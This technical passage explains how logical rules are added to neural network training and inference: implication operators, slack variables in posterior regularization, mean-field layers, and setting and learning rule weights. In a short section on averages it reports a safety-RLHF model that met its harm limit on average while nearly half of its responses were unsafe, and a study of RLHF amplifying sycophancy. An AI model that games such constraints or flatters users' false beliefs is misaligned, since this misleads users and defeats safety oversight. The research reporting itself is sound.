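Training follows the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as each output changes. For a violated Łukasiewicz implication, both labels have gradients of the same size. Lowering "engine failure" from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the violation from 0.6 to 0.5, and so does raising "emergency landing" from 0.3 to 0.4. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3 would all remove the violation. The last pair satisfies the rule because the network no longer predicts an engine failure.

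However, the network's parameters act on the logits, and a small change in a logit changes the sigmoid probability in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.09 for the premise and 0.21 for the conclusion, so in this example the conclusion changes faster at first. If the premise has a probability of 0.6 and the conclusion 0.01, the factors are 0.24 and about 0.01, so the gradient is about 24 times as large for the premise's logit. When the network gives the conclusion a very low probability, training will therefore satisfy the rule mainly by lowering the premise's probability, unless the training labels prevent it.

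Counting violations may not reveal that a classifier has stopped predicting a rule's premise. Al Machot and Al Machot count a violation whenever the thresholded output contains a premise without its conclusion, so if the premise is an engine failure, predicting fewer failures lowers the count. They also divide the count by the number of predicted premises, which partly corrects for this, but a premise that the classifier never predicts is counted in neither number. Measuring how many real engine failures the classifier still finds would reveal the missed ones. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe a related failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies its rules through an unintended interpretation.

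The other scores divide the correction between premise and conclusion differently. Under the Reichenbach implication, the gradient for raising the conclusion equals the premise's value, 0.9, and the gradient for lowering the premise equals 1 minus the conclusion's value, or 0.7. Semantic loss divides both by 0.37, the probability that the rule holds, so the ratio stays the same but the correction is stronger when the rule is less likely to hold. The Gödel implication never lowers the premise, which prevents the network from satisfying the rule that way. However, it raises the conclusion even when both are probably false, such as when the premise has a value of 0.1 and the conclusion 0. The Goguen implication also raises the conclusion in this example, with a gradient ten times as large.

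Lowering the premise is often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues discuss a network that reports a non-black raven, which violates the rule that all ravens are black. The object may really be a black raven, a black object of another kind, a non-black raven, or something that is neither black nor a raven. The last kind is by far the most common, so without further evidence the best guess is that the network was wrong to call the object a raven. The same argument applies to safety reports if most of them mention neither an engine failure nor an emergency landing.

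### Experiments with handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these effects on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with labels for only 1% of the training images. One part of their network recognized digits, and another judged whether two images showed the same digit. The rules connected the two, for example "if x is a zero, and x and y show the same digit, then y is a zero". Training on the labelled images alone gave 95.2% accuracy. They then added the rules for the unlabelled images, varying only the implication operator. The last two columns of the table below show how much of the total change went in the right direction, according to the hidden labels.

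| Implication | Accuracy | Share of gradient on conclusions | Conclusions raised correctly | Premises lowered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | none lowered |

The two implications that acted almost entirely on conclusions made the network worse than training without rules. Raising conclusions at random would be right about 10% of the time, so the Łukasiewicz, Goguen and Gödel implications all did worse than chance on that measure. Lowering premises at random would be right roughly 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the rule, so the high figures for premises are less impressive than they look. The ten digits are also about equally common, whereas the premises in a safety classifier may be rare and dangerous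 to miss, so training could lose many detections despite a similar success rate.

The three best implications differ little in accuracy, and their order changed in a separate run in van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen's *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020). With slightly different settings and a baseline of 95.0%, Łukasiewicz reached 97.0%, Reichenbach 96.9% and Kleene–Dienes 96.1%. Goguen and Gödel again fell below the baseline, at 94.0% and 90.6%. That run also tested single groups of rules. Rules with digits only in the premise, such as "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit", raised accuracy to 95.6%, although they could not provide new positive examples of a digit. About 95% of their gradient lowered the truth values of premises, so the network learned mostly from counterexamples.

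The method of combining groundings affected accuracy more than the choice among the better implications. In the first paper, adding the logarithms of the truth values gave 96.3% accuracy, while joining all groundings with the Łukasiewicz "and" gave 78.2%. With n groundings, this "and" has a gradient only if the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n, so ten groundings with truth values of 0.85 produce a score of 0 and no gradient. Taking the minimum, as the Gödel family does, gave 86.6%, but it corrects only the worst grounding, which may be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. PSL avoids both problems by adding up the weighted violations, and Al Machot and Al Machot average them.

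The highest accuracy in the first paper, 98.0%, came from a larger set of rules and a mixture of operators from different families. Such mixtures satisfy fewer of the usual logical laws, so the wording of a rule matters even more. Ladder networks, a method for learning from unlabelled data without logical rules, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images.

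## Adjusting the output: slack variables and closeness to the model

Violation scores measure how badly a prediction breaks the rules, but they don't determine how far to change it. A small change may leave a contradiction in place, while a large one discards what the network learned from data. Hu and colleagues choose how far to change the prediction by solving an optimization problem. The solution is the reweighting formula, and its derivation explains where the exponential factor comes from. The derivation also shows that the slack variables do less here than in posterior regularization, the older framework they come from.

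### The optimization problem

Let v_g(y) = 1 − r_g(y) be the violation of grounding g in outcome y, and let E_q stand for the average over outcomes drawn from q. Hu and colleagues look for the distribution q and the slack variables ξ that minimize

KL(q‖p) + C Σ_g ξ_g

subject to two conditions for every grounding:

λ_g (1 − E_q[r_g]) ≤ ξ_g and ξ_g ≥ 0

The KL divergence keeps q close to the base model. If E_q[r_g] = 1, every outcome possible under q satisfies the grounding completely, and no slack is needed. Otherwise ξ_g must be at least the expected violation times the rule's confidence λ, and each unit of slack adds a penalty of C to the objective. A hard rule has an infinite λ, so even a tiny violation would make the penalty infinite.

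The KL divergence is strictly convex in q and the conditions are linear, so the problem has only one solution for q. Setting derivatives to zero finds it.

### Deriving the closed form

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a number that acts as the price of breaking it. With multipliers η for the rule constraints, μ for the condition that slack is not negative, and α for the condition that probabilities add up to 1, the Lagrangian is

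L = KL(q‖p) + Σ_g (C − μ_g) ξ_g + Σ_g η_g (λ_g E_q[v_g] − ξ_g) + α (Σ_y q(y) − 1)

The multipliers η and μ cannot be negative. The solution minimizes L over q and ξ and then maximizes the result over the multipliers. The appendix by Hu and colleagues has C + μ where this version has C − μ, but only the minus sign gives the limit on η that their proof relies on.

To find q, take the derivative of L with respect to the probability of a single outcome and set it to zero:

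log q(y) + 1 − log p(y) + Σ_g η_g λ_g v_g(y) + α = 0

Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp( −Σ_g η_g λ_g v_g(y) ) / e^(1+α)

The exponential appears because the KL divergence contains the logarithm of q. Since the denominator is the same for every outcome and the probabilities must sum to 1, it equals the sum of all the numerators, which is the normalizer Z(η). If the network gives an outcome zero probability, so that p(y) is zero, then q(y) is also zero whatever the rules are.

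Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to a slack variable to zero gives C − μ_g − η_g = 0, or η_g = C − μ_g. Because μ_g is at least zero, η_g is at most C, the penalty per unit of slack. If η_g were greater than C, adding slack would always lower the Lagrangian.

Substituting these results into L cancels all the slack terms and leaves −log Z(η). The remaining task is to choose each η_g between 0 and C so that Z is as small as possible. Z adds up terms of the form p(y) · exp(−Σ η_g λ_g v_g(y)), and raising a multiplier shrinks some of these terms and enlarges none. The best choice is the largest value allowed, η_g = C, which gives

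q(y) = p(y) · exp( −Σ_g C λ_g (1 − r_g(y)) ) / Z

Only the product of C and λ matters, and this product is the weight w.

The running example, where the base model gives the rule-breaking outcome "A only" a probability of 0.63, confirms the result. At a weight of 2, the objective is the KL divergence plus twice the expected violation. Keeping p unchanged gives 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. Removing "A only" altogether gives 0.99, all of it divergence. The formula gives a divergence of 0.41 and an expected violation of 0.19, for a total of 0.79, which is the minimum over all distributions.

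### The formula applied to film reviews

The same formula works when the violations lie between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues tested a rule for sentences of the form "A but B", in which the clause after "but" usually decides the overall sentiment. If s is the network's probability that this clause is positive, the truth value of the grounding is (1 + s)/2 when the whole sentence is labeled "positive" and (2 − s)/2 when it is labeled "negative". They set C to 6 and λ to 1, so the rule adds 6 times the difference between these values, or 6s − 3, to the log-odds of "positive".

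Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.3 probability of being positive but the last clause 0.9. The rule adds 2.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and raises the sentence's probability to 0.83. However certain the network is about the clause, the rule can change the log-odds by at most 3, because it averages the truth values of its two implications. Combining them with the Łukasiewicz "and" instead would raise the limit to 6, the same effect as doubling the weight.

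When Hu and colleagues applied the projection to a network they had trained without rules, accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences rose from 87.2% to 87.9%, or about 13 more correct answers among 1,821 test sentences. Only about 15% of the sentences contain "but", so the rule could change few predictions. Training the network to imitate q produced larger gains.

### Targets, slack bounds and slack prices

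Slack has a larger role in posterior regularization. Ganchev and colleagues designed the framework mainly for training models on unlabelled text. Training alternates between projecting the model's distribution onto the set that meets the constraints and refitting the model to the result. Each constraint has a target b, which for a rule is the expected violation that the designer accepts:

E_q[v] ≤ b

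The nearest distribution that meets the target b again equals p(y) · exp(−η v(y)) / Z, but η now depends on b. A program can find η by raising it from zero until the expected violation is at most b. In the running example with a target of 0.15, the expected violation exceeds the target by 0.48 when η is 0, by 0.235 when η is 1 and by 0.037 when η is 2, and it meets the target when η is 2.27. When the violation can only be 0 or 1, this η is the log-odds of a violation under p minus the log-odds of the target, here 0.53 − (−1.73). If the base model already meets the target, η stays at zero and q equals p.

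It can be impossible to meet several targets at once. Suppose a report certainly mentions an engine failure, which implies an emergency landing under one rule and no emergency landing under another. The expected violations of the two rules then add up to 1, so no distribution can bring both below 0.15. A designer may miss such conflicts when a program generates thousands of constraints from data.

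Ganchev and colleagues therefore allow slack, ξ, in one of two ways. The first limits the total slack to a fixed amount ε, but the problem still has no solution if ε is too small. The second adds a penalty to the objective, equal to σ times the total slack, which caps the multiplier at σ. With σ = 2, the multiplier in the example stops at 2, short of the 2.27 needed to meet the target of 0.15. The violation is then 0.187, so the slack is 0.187 − 0.15 = 0.037.

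A slack bound of 0.037 gives the same distribution. Ganchev and colleagues note that every bound has a matching slack penalty, but the match depends on the base model. If the network had started with a violation of 0.40, a multiplier of 1.33 would have met the target, so a penalty of 2 would have left no slack.

With many constraints, the result also depends on how the slacks are combined into one penalty. If each slack is penalized separately and the penalties are added, each multiplier has its own cap. If only the largest slack is penalized, the sum of the multipliers cannot exceed the penalty's weight. Ganchev and colleagues combined these two designs to learn parts of speech from unlabelled text. For each pair of a word and a tag, they took the highest probability of that tag at any occurrence of the word, then penalized the sum of these maxima. This penalty depends mainly on how many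 different tags a word takes, and much less on how often it takes them.

Hu and colleagues set every target to zero. An expected violation is never negative, and a finite multiplier cannot bring it to exactly zero if the network gives any probability to an outcome that breaks the rule. The multiplier therefore always rises to its cap. The slack equals λ times the remaining violation, and the penalty on it equals w times the expected violation. Adding this penalty directly to the KL divergence, without slack variables, would give the same q.

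The zero target saves computation because the multiplier is known in advance. With other targets, a program must search for the multiplier, and each step of the search requires a new calculation over the whole distribution. Ganchev and colleagues call this projection the main bottleneck of their method. However, a zero target keeps lowering the probability of violations even after they have become acceptably rare. If the network gives a violation a probability of 0.10, a target of 0.15 leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas a zero target with a weight of 2 reduces that probability to 0.015.

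In other work on constraints, such as *DiffSlack* (2026), "slack" can mean the opposite, the margin by which an output satisfies an inequality. The *DiffSlack* network predicts these margins together with the output, which turns the inequalities into equations. A further layer then adjusts the output until the equations hold.

### Choosing how strongly to apply a rule

Each weight gives a different compromise between the rule and the base model. The table shows the results for the running example.

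| Weight | Expected violation | KL divergence from p | Probability of engine failure (A) | Probability of emergency landing (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.123 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.412 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.843 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.994 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The weight is the rate at which divergence rises as violation falls (the two middle columns). At a weight of 2, reducing the violation by a further 0.01 raises the divergence by about 0.02. As the weight increases, further reductions therefore add more divergence. Going from a weight of 0 to 1 adds 0.5 units of divergence per unit of violation removed, and going from 4 to infinity adds 5.

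If a program only needs yes-or-no answers, most of this range makes no difference to the answers for any one report. The most probable outcome changes from "A only" to "both" at a weight of 0.85, and the probability of an emergency landing passes 0.5 at a weight of 1.01. Higher weights do not change the answers for this report, but they start to override the network on reports where it is more certain. A designer can therefore choose the weight by comparing accuracy and rule violations on labelled examples that the network did not see in training.

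A designer who knows an acceptable rate of violations can set it as a target instead and let a program find the multiplier. A target of 0.15 limits the probability that a report mentions an engine failure without an emergency landing, but it does not mean that 85% of engine failures lead to landings. In the example, the adjusted distribution that meets this target has an 81% probability of a landing given an engine failure.

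Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that any non-negotiable requirement should be stated as an explicit target. A penalty weight has no meaning by itself, so finding one that produces the desired level takes trial and error. In their example, making at least half of a network's parameters equal to zero took seven complete training runs with fixed penalties, while a method that adjusts the multiplier during training needs one. In another test, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but adjustable multipliers did so for a wide range of settings.

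They also object that fixed penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas changing a target from 0.05 to 0.15 visibly changes the requirement. However, they accept that penalties may be more suitable for preferences, which include many soft rules.

The difference matters more when rules act on a network's parameters than when they act directly on its output. The projection is convex in q, so in the running example every violation level between 0 and 0.63 has a weight that produces it. Training a network is not a convex problem, so there may be levels that no fixed weight produces. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the minimum is at x = π/6. Replacing the limit with a penalty of c · sin x moves the minimum to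 π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and to 0 if c is above 1, which reduces sin x more than the limit requires. No value of c puts the minimum at π/6.

### Constraints on averages and single cases

An expected violation of 0.15 still leaves a 15% chance that an outcome drawn from q breaks the rule. A constraint on an average count can allow an even higher chance. If a sentence must have at least one verb on average, a distribution can meet the constraint by giving probability one half to a reading with two verbs and one half to a reading with none. Ganchev and colleagues accept this because requiring a verb in every reading would link each word's tag to all the others, and their fast algorithms depend on links between neighbouring words only.

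A target of exactly zero for the average violation rules out violations in every possible case, because a violation is never negative. A positive target on a yes-or-no violation only limits the probability of failure. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) applies a zero target to networks whose parameters have probability distributions. In the projection, a zero target rules out all violations only if there is no slack, which means the weight is infinite.

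Even then, thresholding each label separately can produce an output that violates a hard rule. Suppose the rule requires exactly one of three labels, and q gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Every combination of labels with positive probability obeys the rule, but a threshold of 0.5 selects no label. Choosing the most probable combination avoids the problem.

Averaging over many inputs weakens a constraint further, because small violations on some inputs can offset large ones on others. This has been a practical problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences. Safety versions of RLHF often require the average harm score to stay below a limit while a KL term keeps the model close to its starting point. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback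 via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a model that met its limit on average even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe, because the negative scores of safe responses cancelled the positive scores of unsafe ones. Rule violations cannot be negative, but if the target is an average of 0.15 over two reports, one report can still have a violation of 0.30 if the other has none.

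Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, solve the same projection problem for both kinds of average. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and look for the distribution closest to the RLHF-trained model that does so no more often than the model did before RLHF. The solution subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, and the penalty is zero where RLHF has not increased agreement. With a separate multiplier for each prompt, agreement cannot rise on any prompt, but computing so many multipliers takes too much computation to be practical, and they may not carry over to new prompts. A single multiplier for all prompts takes less computation but controls only the average, so agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Shapira and colleagues proved that these corrections are the smallest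 possible, but did not train a model with them.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also constrains the average rather than every response, because a limit on each response would make training depend on the single worst one and make the optimization brittle. A classifier with a few labels does not have this problem because a program can check all of its possible outcomes.

### Computing the adjusted distribution

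The exponential factor for one outcome is easy to compute, but the normalizer Z is harder because it is a sum over all outcomes. Listing them works for the four outcomes of the running example or the two possible labels of a film review, but not for the trillions of outcomes in the road-scene data.

Ganchev and colleagues prove that if p is a product of factors over small groups of labels, and the violations are a sum over the same groups, then q is also a product of factors over those groups. Any exact algorithm that works for p therefore works for q. Rules that link only a few labels at a time often meet this condition.

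Hu and colleagues use such an algorithm, dynamic programming, to find names in text. Their network gives each word one of 17 tags, which mark its position in a name and the type of name. Hard rules exclude impossible neighbours, such as a tag for the inside of an organization's name directly after one for the beginning of a person's name. A sentence of 20 words has about 4 × 10²⁴ possible taggings. The algorithm moves through the sentence and stores, for each tag of the current word, the total weight of all taggings up to that word that end in that tag. Extending these totals by one word involves only the 17 × 17 pairs of neighbouring tags, or 5,491 pairs for the whole sentence. A second pass in the opposite direction then gives the probability of every tag at every word.

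The method becomes impractical when rules link distant words, such as names at corresponding positions in a list. For these rules, Hu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which starts from any outcome and repeatedly redraws one label given the current values of the others. In the running example at a weight of 2, the program redraws B as true with probability 0.76 if A is true and 0.30 if A is false. It redraws A as true with probability 0.90 if B is true and 0.55 if B is false. In the long run, the program visits "A only" 18.7% of the time, which matches that outcome's probability under q.

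Gibbs sampling never computes Z, but it may need many steps, and strong rules can leave it stuck. If a hard rule makes A and B equivalent, the sampler can never move from both true to both false, because it changes one label at a time and changing either alone would break the rule. Gibbs sampling is still widely used. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) notes that the original neural Markov logic networks, which score possible worlds with a neural network, used it for both training and prediction.

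Exact inference is also possible in principle for Markov logic. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) explains that inference reduces to a first-order version of weighted model counting, the calculation behind semantic loss. Some algorithms do this calculation quickly by treating interchangeable objects as a group. A neural network removes this advantage because it gives each object its own probabilities.

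### Mean-field layers: LogicMP

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LogicMP*, use a faster approximation that runs as an extra layer on top of a network. It replaces q with the closest distribution in which all labels are independent, a technique known as the mean-field approximation. The layer repeatedly updates each label's log-odds, starting from the network's logit and adding the influence of every grounding that contains the label. For the rule A ⇒ B with weight w, the updates are

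log-odds of B = logit of B + w · P(A)

log-odds of A = logit of A − w · (1 − P(B))

Each update uses the probabilities from the previous round. The conclusion's log-odds rise in proportion to the probability of the premise, and the premise's log-odds fall in proportion to the probability that the conclusion is false. In the running example at a weight of 2, the first round changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.90 and 0.30 to 0.69 and 0.72. After a few more rounds they settle at 0.83 and 0.69, while the exact values are 0.78 and 0.66. Multiplying the approximate probabilities of A and not-B gives a violation probability of 0.26 instead of the exact 0.19. The error grows for hard rules, because independent labels can rule out "A only" completely only if A has a probability of 0 or B has a probability of 1, whereas the exact values under a hard rule are 0.73 and 0.81.

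The layer is fast because it adds up the influence of many groundings without listing them. In one test, Xu and colleagues used it to group the words on scanned forms into blocks. The rule is that if words a and b are in the same block, and b and c are too, then so are a and c. The total influence on the pair (a, c) is the sum over all b of P(a, b) · P(b, c), which is a matrix multiplication. A form with 512 words has about 262,000 pairs and 134 million groundings, and the layer processes them in 0.03 seconds. Compiling the same rule into a circuit for exact semantic loss took 0.38 seconds for five words, almost two hours for eight and more than a day for nine.

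The table compares LogicMP with the same or a similar network without rules and with an earlier method that uses rules. Scores run from 0 to 100. The scores for forms and names are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct items found. The scores for the university and citation data are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a system ranks true facts above false ones.

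| Task | No rules | Earlier rule method | LogicMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks on forms | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Blocks of more than 20 words | 46.7 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Relations in a university department | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| Duplicate records in citation data | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| Names in news text | 90.0 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

The earlier method used on the forms is a simplified semantic loss that penalizes each group of three words separately. LogicMP helped most on long blocks, probably because the rule can connect distant words through the words between them.

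The large gains on the university and citation data mainly reflect LogicMP's speed. It processed groundings about ten times as fast as the earlier method, so Xu and colleagues could train on 20 million instead of 16,000, and they attribute the improvement to the extra training. For names in news text, the earlier method is the adjusted distribution of Hu and colleagues, and the two differ by only 0.2 points. A layer that learned from data which tags follow one another reached 91.1 without any written rules. The rule about lists added only another 0.2 points to LogicMP's overall score because fewer than 2% of the names occur in lists. On the texts that contain lists, LogicMP raised the F1 score from 94.7 to 97.4.

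## What a rule's confidence means and how it is set or learned

So far we have treated the weight w as given. People who write rules rarely think in weights, and are more likely to say they are 85% confident that an engine failure (A) implies an emergency landing (B). That statement can mean several things, each leading to a different weight. In the running example, where the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3, the weights range from 0.64 to 5.1.

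### Meanings of "85% confident"

Following Markov logic, a rule's weight can be set to the log-odds of its confidence. Richardson and Domingos describe a formula's weight as the log-odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, other things being equal. A confidence of 0.85 then gives a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. However, the rule holds with a probability of only 0.77 in the adjusted distribution. This is because the weight multiplies the base model's odds that the rule holds, which are 0.37 to 0.63 (about 0.59), by 5.67, giving odds of 3.33.

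The weight needed to reach a chosen probability also depends on the base model's starting point, so it equals the log-odds of the target minus the log-odds under the base model. If 85% is the probability that the rule should hold for this report, the weight is 2.27, as already found for a target violation of 0.15. If 85% is instead the probability of an emergency landing given an engine failure, the starting point is the network's 0.3, with log-odds of −0.85, and the weight is 2.58. A program that ignores the network and treats all four outcomes as equally likely gets a weight of only 0.64, because the rule holds in three of the four outcomes and its log-odds therefore start at ln 3 = 1.10.

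Hu and colleagues instead multiply the confidence by a strength, which was 6 for film reviews. A confidence of 0.85 would then give a weight of 5.1, only 15% less than the weight at full confidence. Multiplying a rule's penalty in a training loss by the same confidence also reduces the penalty by 15%.

| Meaning of "85%" | Weight | Probability that the rule holds | Probability of B given A |
|---|---|---|---|
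| How often the rule holds, starting from equally likely outcomes | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Log-odds | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Probability that the rule holds for this report | 2.27 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Probability of B given A | 2.58 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Multiplier on a strength of 6 | 5.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The multiplier and the log-odds differ most for doubtful rules. If a rule's author is 50% confident in it, the log-odds give a weight of zero, so the rule has no effect. The multiplier gives a weight of 3, which makes the rule hold with a probability of 0.92.

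Log-odds are appropriate if the confidence describes a separate source of evidence. Suppose an expert who is right 85% of the time says that a report satisfies the rule. By Bayes' theorem, the network's odds that it does are multiplied by 0.85/0.15, whatever those odds were, so the final probability still depends on the network's estimate. Fixing the final probability at 0.85 instead overrides that estimate and requires a different weight for every report. If the network had given the emergency landing a probability of 0.8, the rule would already hold with a probability of 0.82, and a weight of 0.22 would be enough to reach 0.85. Keeping the weight at 2.27 would raise the rule's probability to 0.98.

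A confidence taken from data needs the same care. If only 2% of reports mention an engine failure, the rule holds in at least 98% of all reports, even if no failure ever leads to an emergency landing. So someone who says the rule is right 85% of the time probably means in 85% of engine failures, and a program that treats the figure as a share of all reports would be using it incorrectly.

### Rules that repeat or overlap

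Weights add up, so writing a rule twice doubles its weight. If a rule has a weight of 1.73, adding a second copy can raise the probability that it holds from 0.77 to 0.95, the same probability that one rule with a log-odds confidence of 97% would give. Doubling the weight is correct if two experts reached the same conclusion independently, but not if both took it from the same manual. Duplicates can also be hard to recognize because the same rule can be worded differently. For example, "no emergency landing implies no engine failure" is logically equivalent to "an engine failure implies an emergency landing".

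Rules can count the same evidence twice even if they only partly overlap. Suppose one rule is that an engine failure implies an emergency landing, and another is that an engine fire does. If a sentence in a report describes an engine that caught fire and stopped, it makes both premises true, and the log-odds of a landing rise by the sum of the two weights. But once the failure is known, the fire may add little evidence of a landing.

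Rules can affect each other even without evidence for both premises. In a Markov logic network with the single rule A ⇒ B, where B is an emergency landing and the rule's weight is 1.73, the probability of B given A is 0.85. Adding a second rule with the same weight, that bad weather implies B, raises this probability to 0.91 even when the weather is unknown. Richardson and Domingos attribute this to the atom the rules share, since it may be impossible to change the truth of one formula without changing that of another.

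The penalty for breaking a rule also depends on how the rule is divided. The system splits compound formulas into simpler clauses and divides the weight equally among them. For example, if a rule with a weight of 2 requires both an emergency landing and an inspection after an engine failure, each requirement gets a weight of 1. A report of an engine failure with a landing but no inspection then has a penalty of 1, instead of the 2 it would have if the formula were kept whole.

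One recommended way to set weights by hand is to write down the probability with which each formula should hold, treat these probabilities as if they were frequencies in data, and fit all the weights together. Fitting them together accounts for overlap between formulas, so two copies of a rule would share the weight that one copy would need on its own.

### Rules that conflict

Rules in the same set often contradict each other on particular inputs. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) compares rule sets for five labelling tasks, such as recognizing spam or finding the topic of a question. In three of the tasks, 22% to 30% of the inputs covered by at least one rule received contradictory labels, compared with less than 3% in the other two.

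In the reweighting formula, conflicting rules can lower the probability of a premise they share. Suppose that under one rule an engine failure implies an emergency landing, under another it implies no emergency landing, and both rules have a weight of 1.73. Every outcome with an engine failure breaks exactly one rule, so the equal weights cancel and the probability of an emergency landing given a failure stays at 0.30. But the probability of a failure falls from 0.90 to 0.61, because only outcomes without a failure satisfy both rules. Requiring each rule to hold with a probability of 0.85 would lower the probability of a failure to exactly 0.30, because it is the sum of the two rules' violation probabilities, which would be 0.15 each.

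In PSL, which looks for the single best set of truth values, the result of a conflict depends on the form of the penalty. Let y be the truth value of an emergency landing. One rule favours 0 with weight w₁, and another favours 1 with weight w₂. With PSL's linear penalty, the total is

w₁ · y + w₂ · (1 − y)

This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one of the ends. With weights of 1.1 and 1.0, y is exactly 0, as it would be with weights of 100 and 1. If the weights are equal, every value of y is equally good. Bach and colleagues call this behaviour "winner take all", and offer a squared penalty as an alternative:

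w₁ · y² + w₂ · (1 − y)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives y = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Weights of 1.1 and 1.0 now give y ≈ 0.48, which reflects almost evenly balanced evidence.

The squared penalty also helps when a hard rule allows only one of two labels. In an example from the same paper, the evidence supports one label at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, but their truth values may not add up to more than 1. With linear penalties, a split is optimal if the first label gets between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second gets the rest. This includes 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the label with weaker support. The squared penalty has a single solution, 0.65 and 0.35.

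But under squared penalties, a soft rule never completely overrides a conflicting one. With weights of 10 and 1, y is still 0.09. Small violations also add very little to the penalty, since a violation of 0.1 counts as 0.01. Duplicating a rule is riskier under the linear penalty, where one extra copy can change the answer from 0 to 1, than under the squared penalty, where the same copy moves the answer only part of the way.

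### Learning weights from data

With enough labelled examples, a program can choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. For a Markov logic network, Richardson and Domingos give the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which to change each weight:

change in log-likelihood per unit of wᵢ = nᵢ(observed) − E[nᵢ]

Here nᵢ(observed) is the number of groundings of rule i that hold in the data, and E[nᵢ] is the expected number under the model's current weights. If the observed number is higher than the expected number, the weight should rise. Learning ends when the two numbers agree for every rule, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum.

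When the model starts from a network's predictions, the same gradient applies, but the learned weight measures how much correction the network still needs. Suppose 1,000 reports mention an engine failure and 850 of them also mention an emergency landing. If the network's predictions imply only 700 landings, the gradient at a weight of zero is 150, and the weight rises until the model's expected count is 850. If the predictions already imply 850, the weight stays at zero. If they imply 900, the weight becomes negative, which has the same effect as a positive weight on the opposite of the rule. PSL does not allow negative weights, so in that case its weight would stay at zero. A weight near zero therefore does not show that the rule is false.

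The gradient is hard to compute. Counting a rule's true groundings is intractable in general as rules get longer, and computing the expected number requires a sum over all possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos tried to estimate this expectation by Gibbs sampling, but the sampler did not converge in a reasonable time and the results were poor. They instead maximized the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each atom's probability given the true values of all the others, which avoids the sum over worlds. However, the learned weights then suit cases where the neighbouring labels are known, and many of those labels are unknown at prediction time.

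For PSL, Bach and colleagues instead approximate the expected violation by the violation in the most probable assignment, which PSL can find efficiently. They expect this to work best when the model concentrates its probability on a few assignments. They also divide each gradient by the rule's number of groundings, so that rules with many groundings do not dominate the updates.

Learning the weights solves part of the problem of duplicated rules. The likelihood depends only on the total weight of two identical rules, so it does not determine how to divide that total between them. Richardson and Domingos add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. This penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smallest when the two copies share the total equally. The predictions are then correct, but neither weight measures how much evidence there is for the rule.

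Each predicate can have its own formula, with a weight that roughly reflects how often the predicate is true. Without this separate weight, a rule's weight has to reflect both how often its predicates are true and how they depend on each other. In a neurosymbolic system, the network's logits can replace the separate weights, with a different value for every input.

### Learning the weights and the network together

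Marra, Diligenti and colleagues (2020), in *Relational Neural Machines*, combine the two parts in one distribution. With fixed weights, it is the distribution that the reweighting formula gives. To make training manageable, they treat each grounding as if it were independent of the others, which leads to an explicit formula for the best weight:

w = ln( s/(1 − s) ) − ln( n⁺/n⁻ )

Here s is the share of groundings that hold in the data, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of truth assignments to the rule's atoms that satisfy and break it. For A ⇒ B, n⁺ is 3 and n⁻ is 1, so a rule that holds in 85% of its groundings gets the weight of 0.64 in the first row of the table above. With two atoms in the premise, n⁺ is 7 and n⁻ is 1, and the same 85% gives a weight of −0.21, because random truth values would satisfy the rule 87.5% of the time.

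If some labels are missing, the program fills them in with the most probable assignment, recalculates the weights, updates the network, and repeats. This can reinforce a rule, because the filled-in labels already reflect its influence and may satisfy it more often than the real labels would. That would raise s and therefore the rule's weight.

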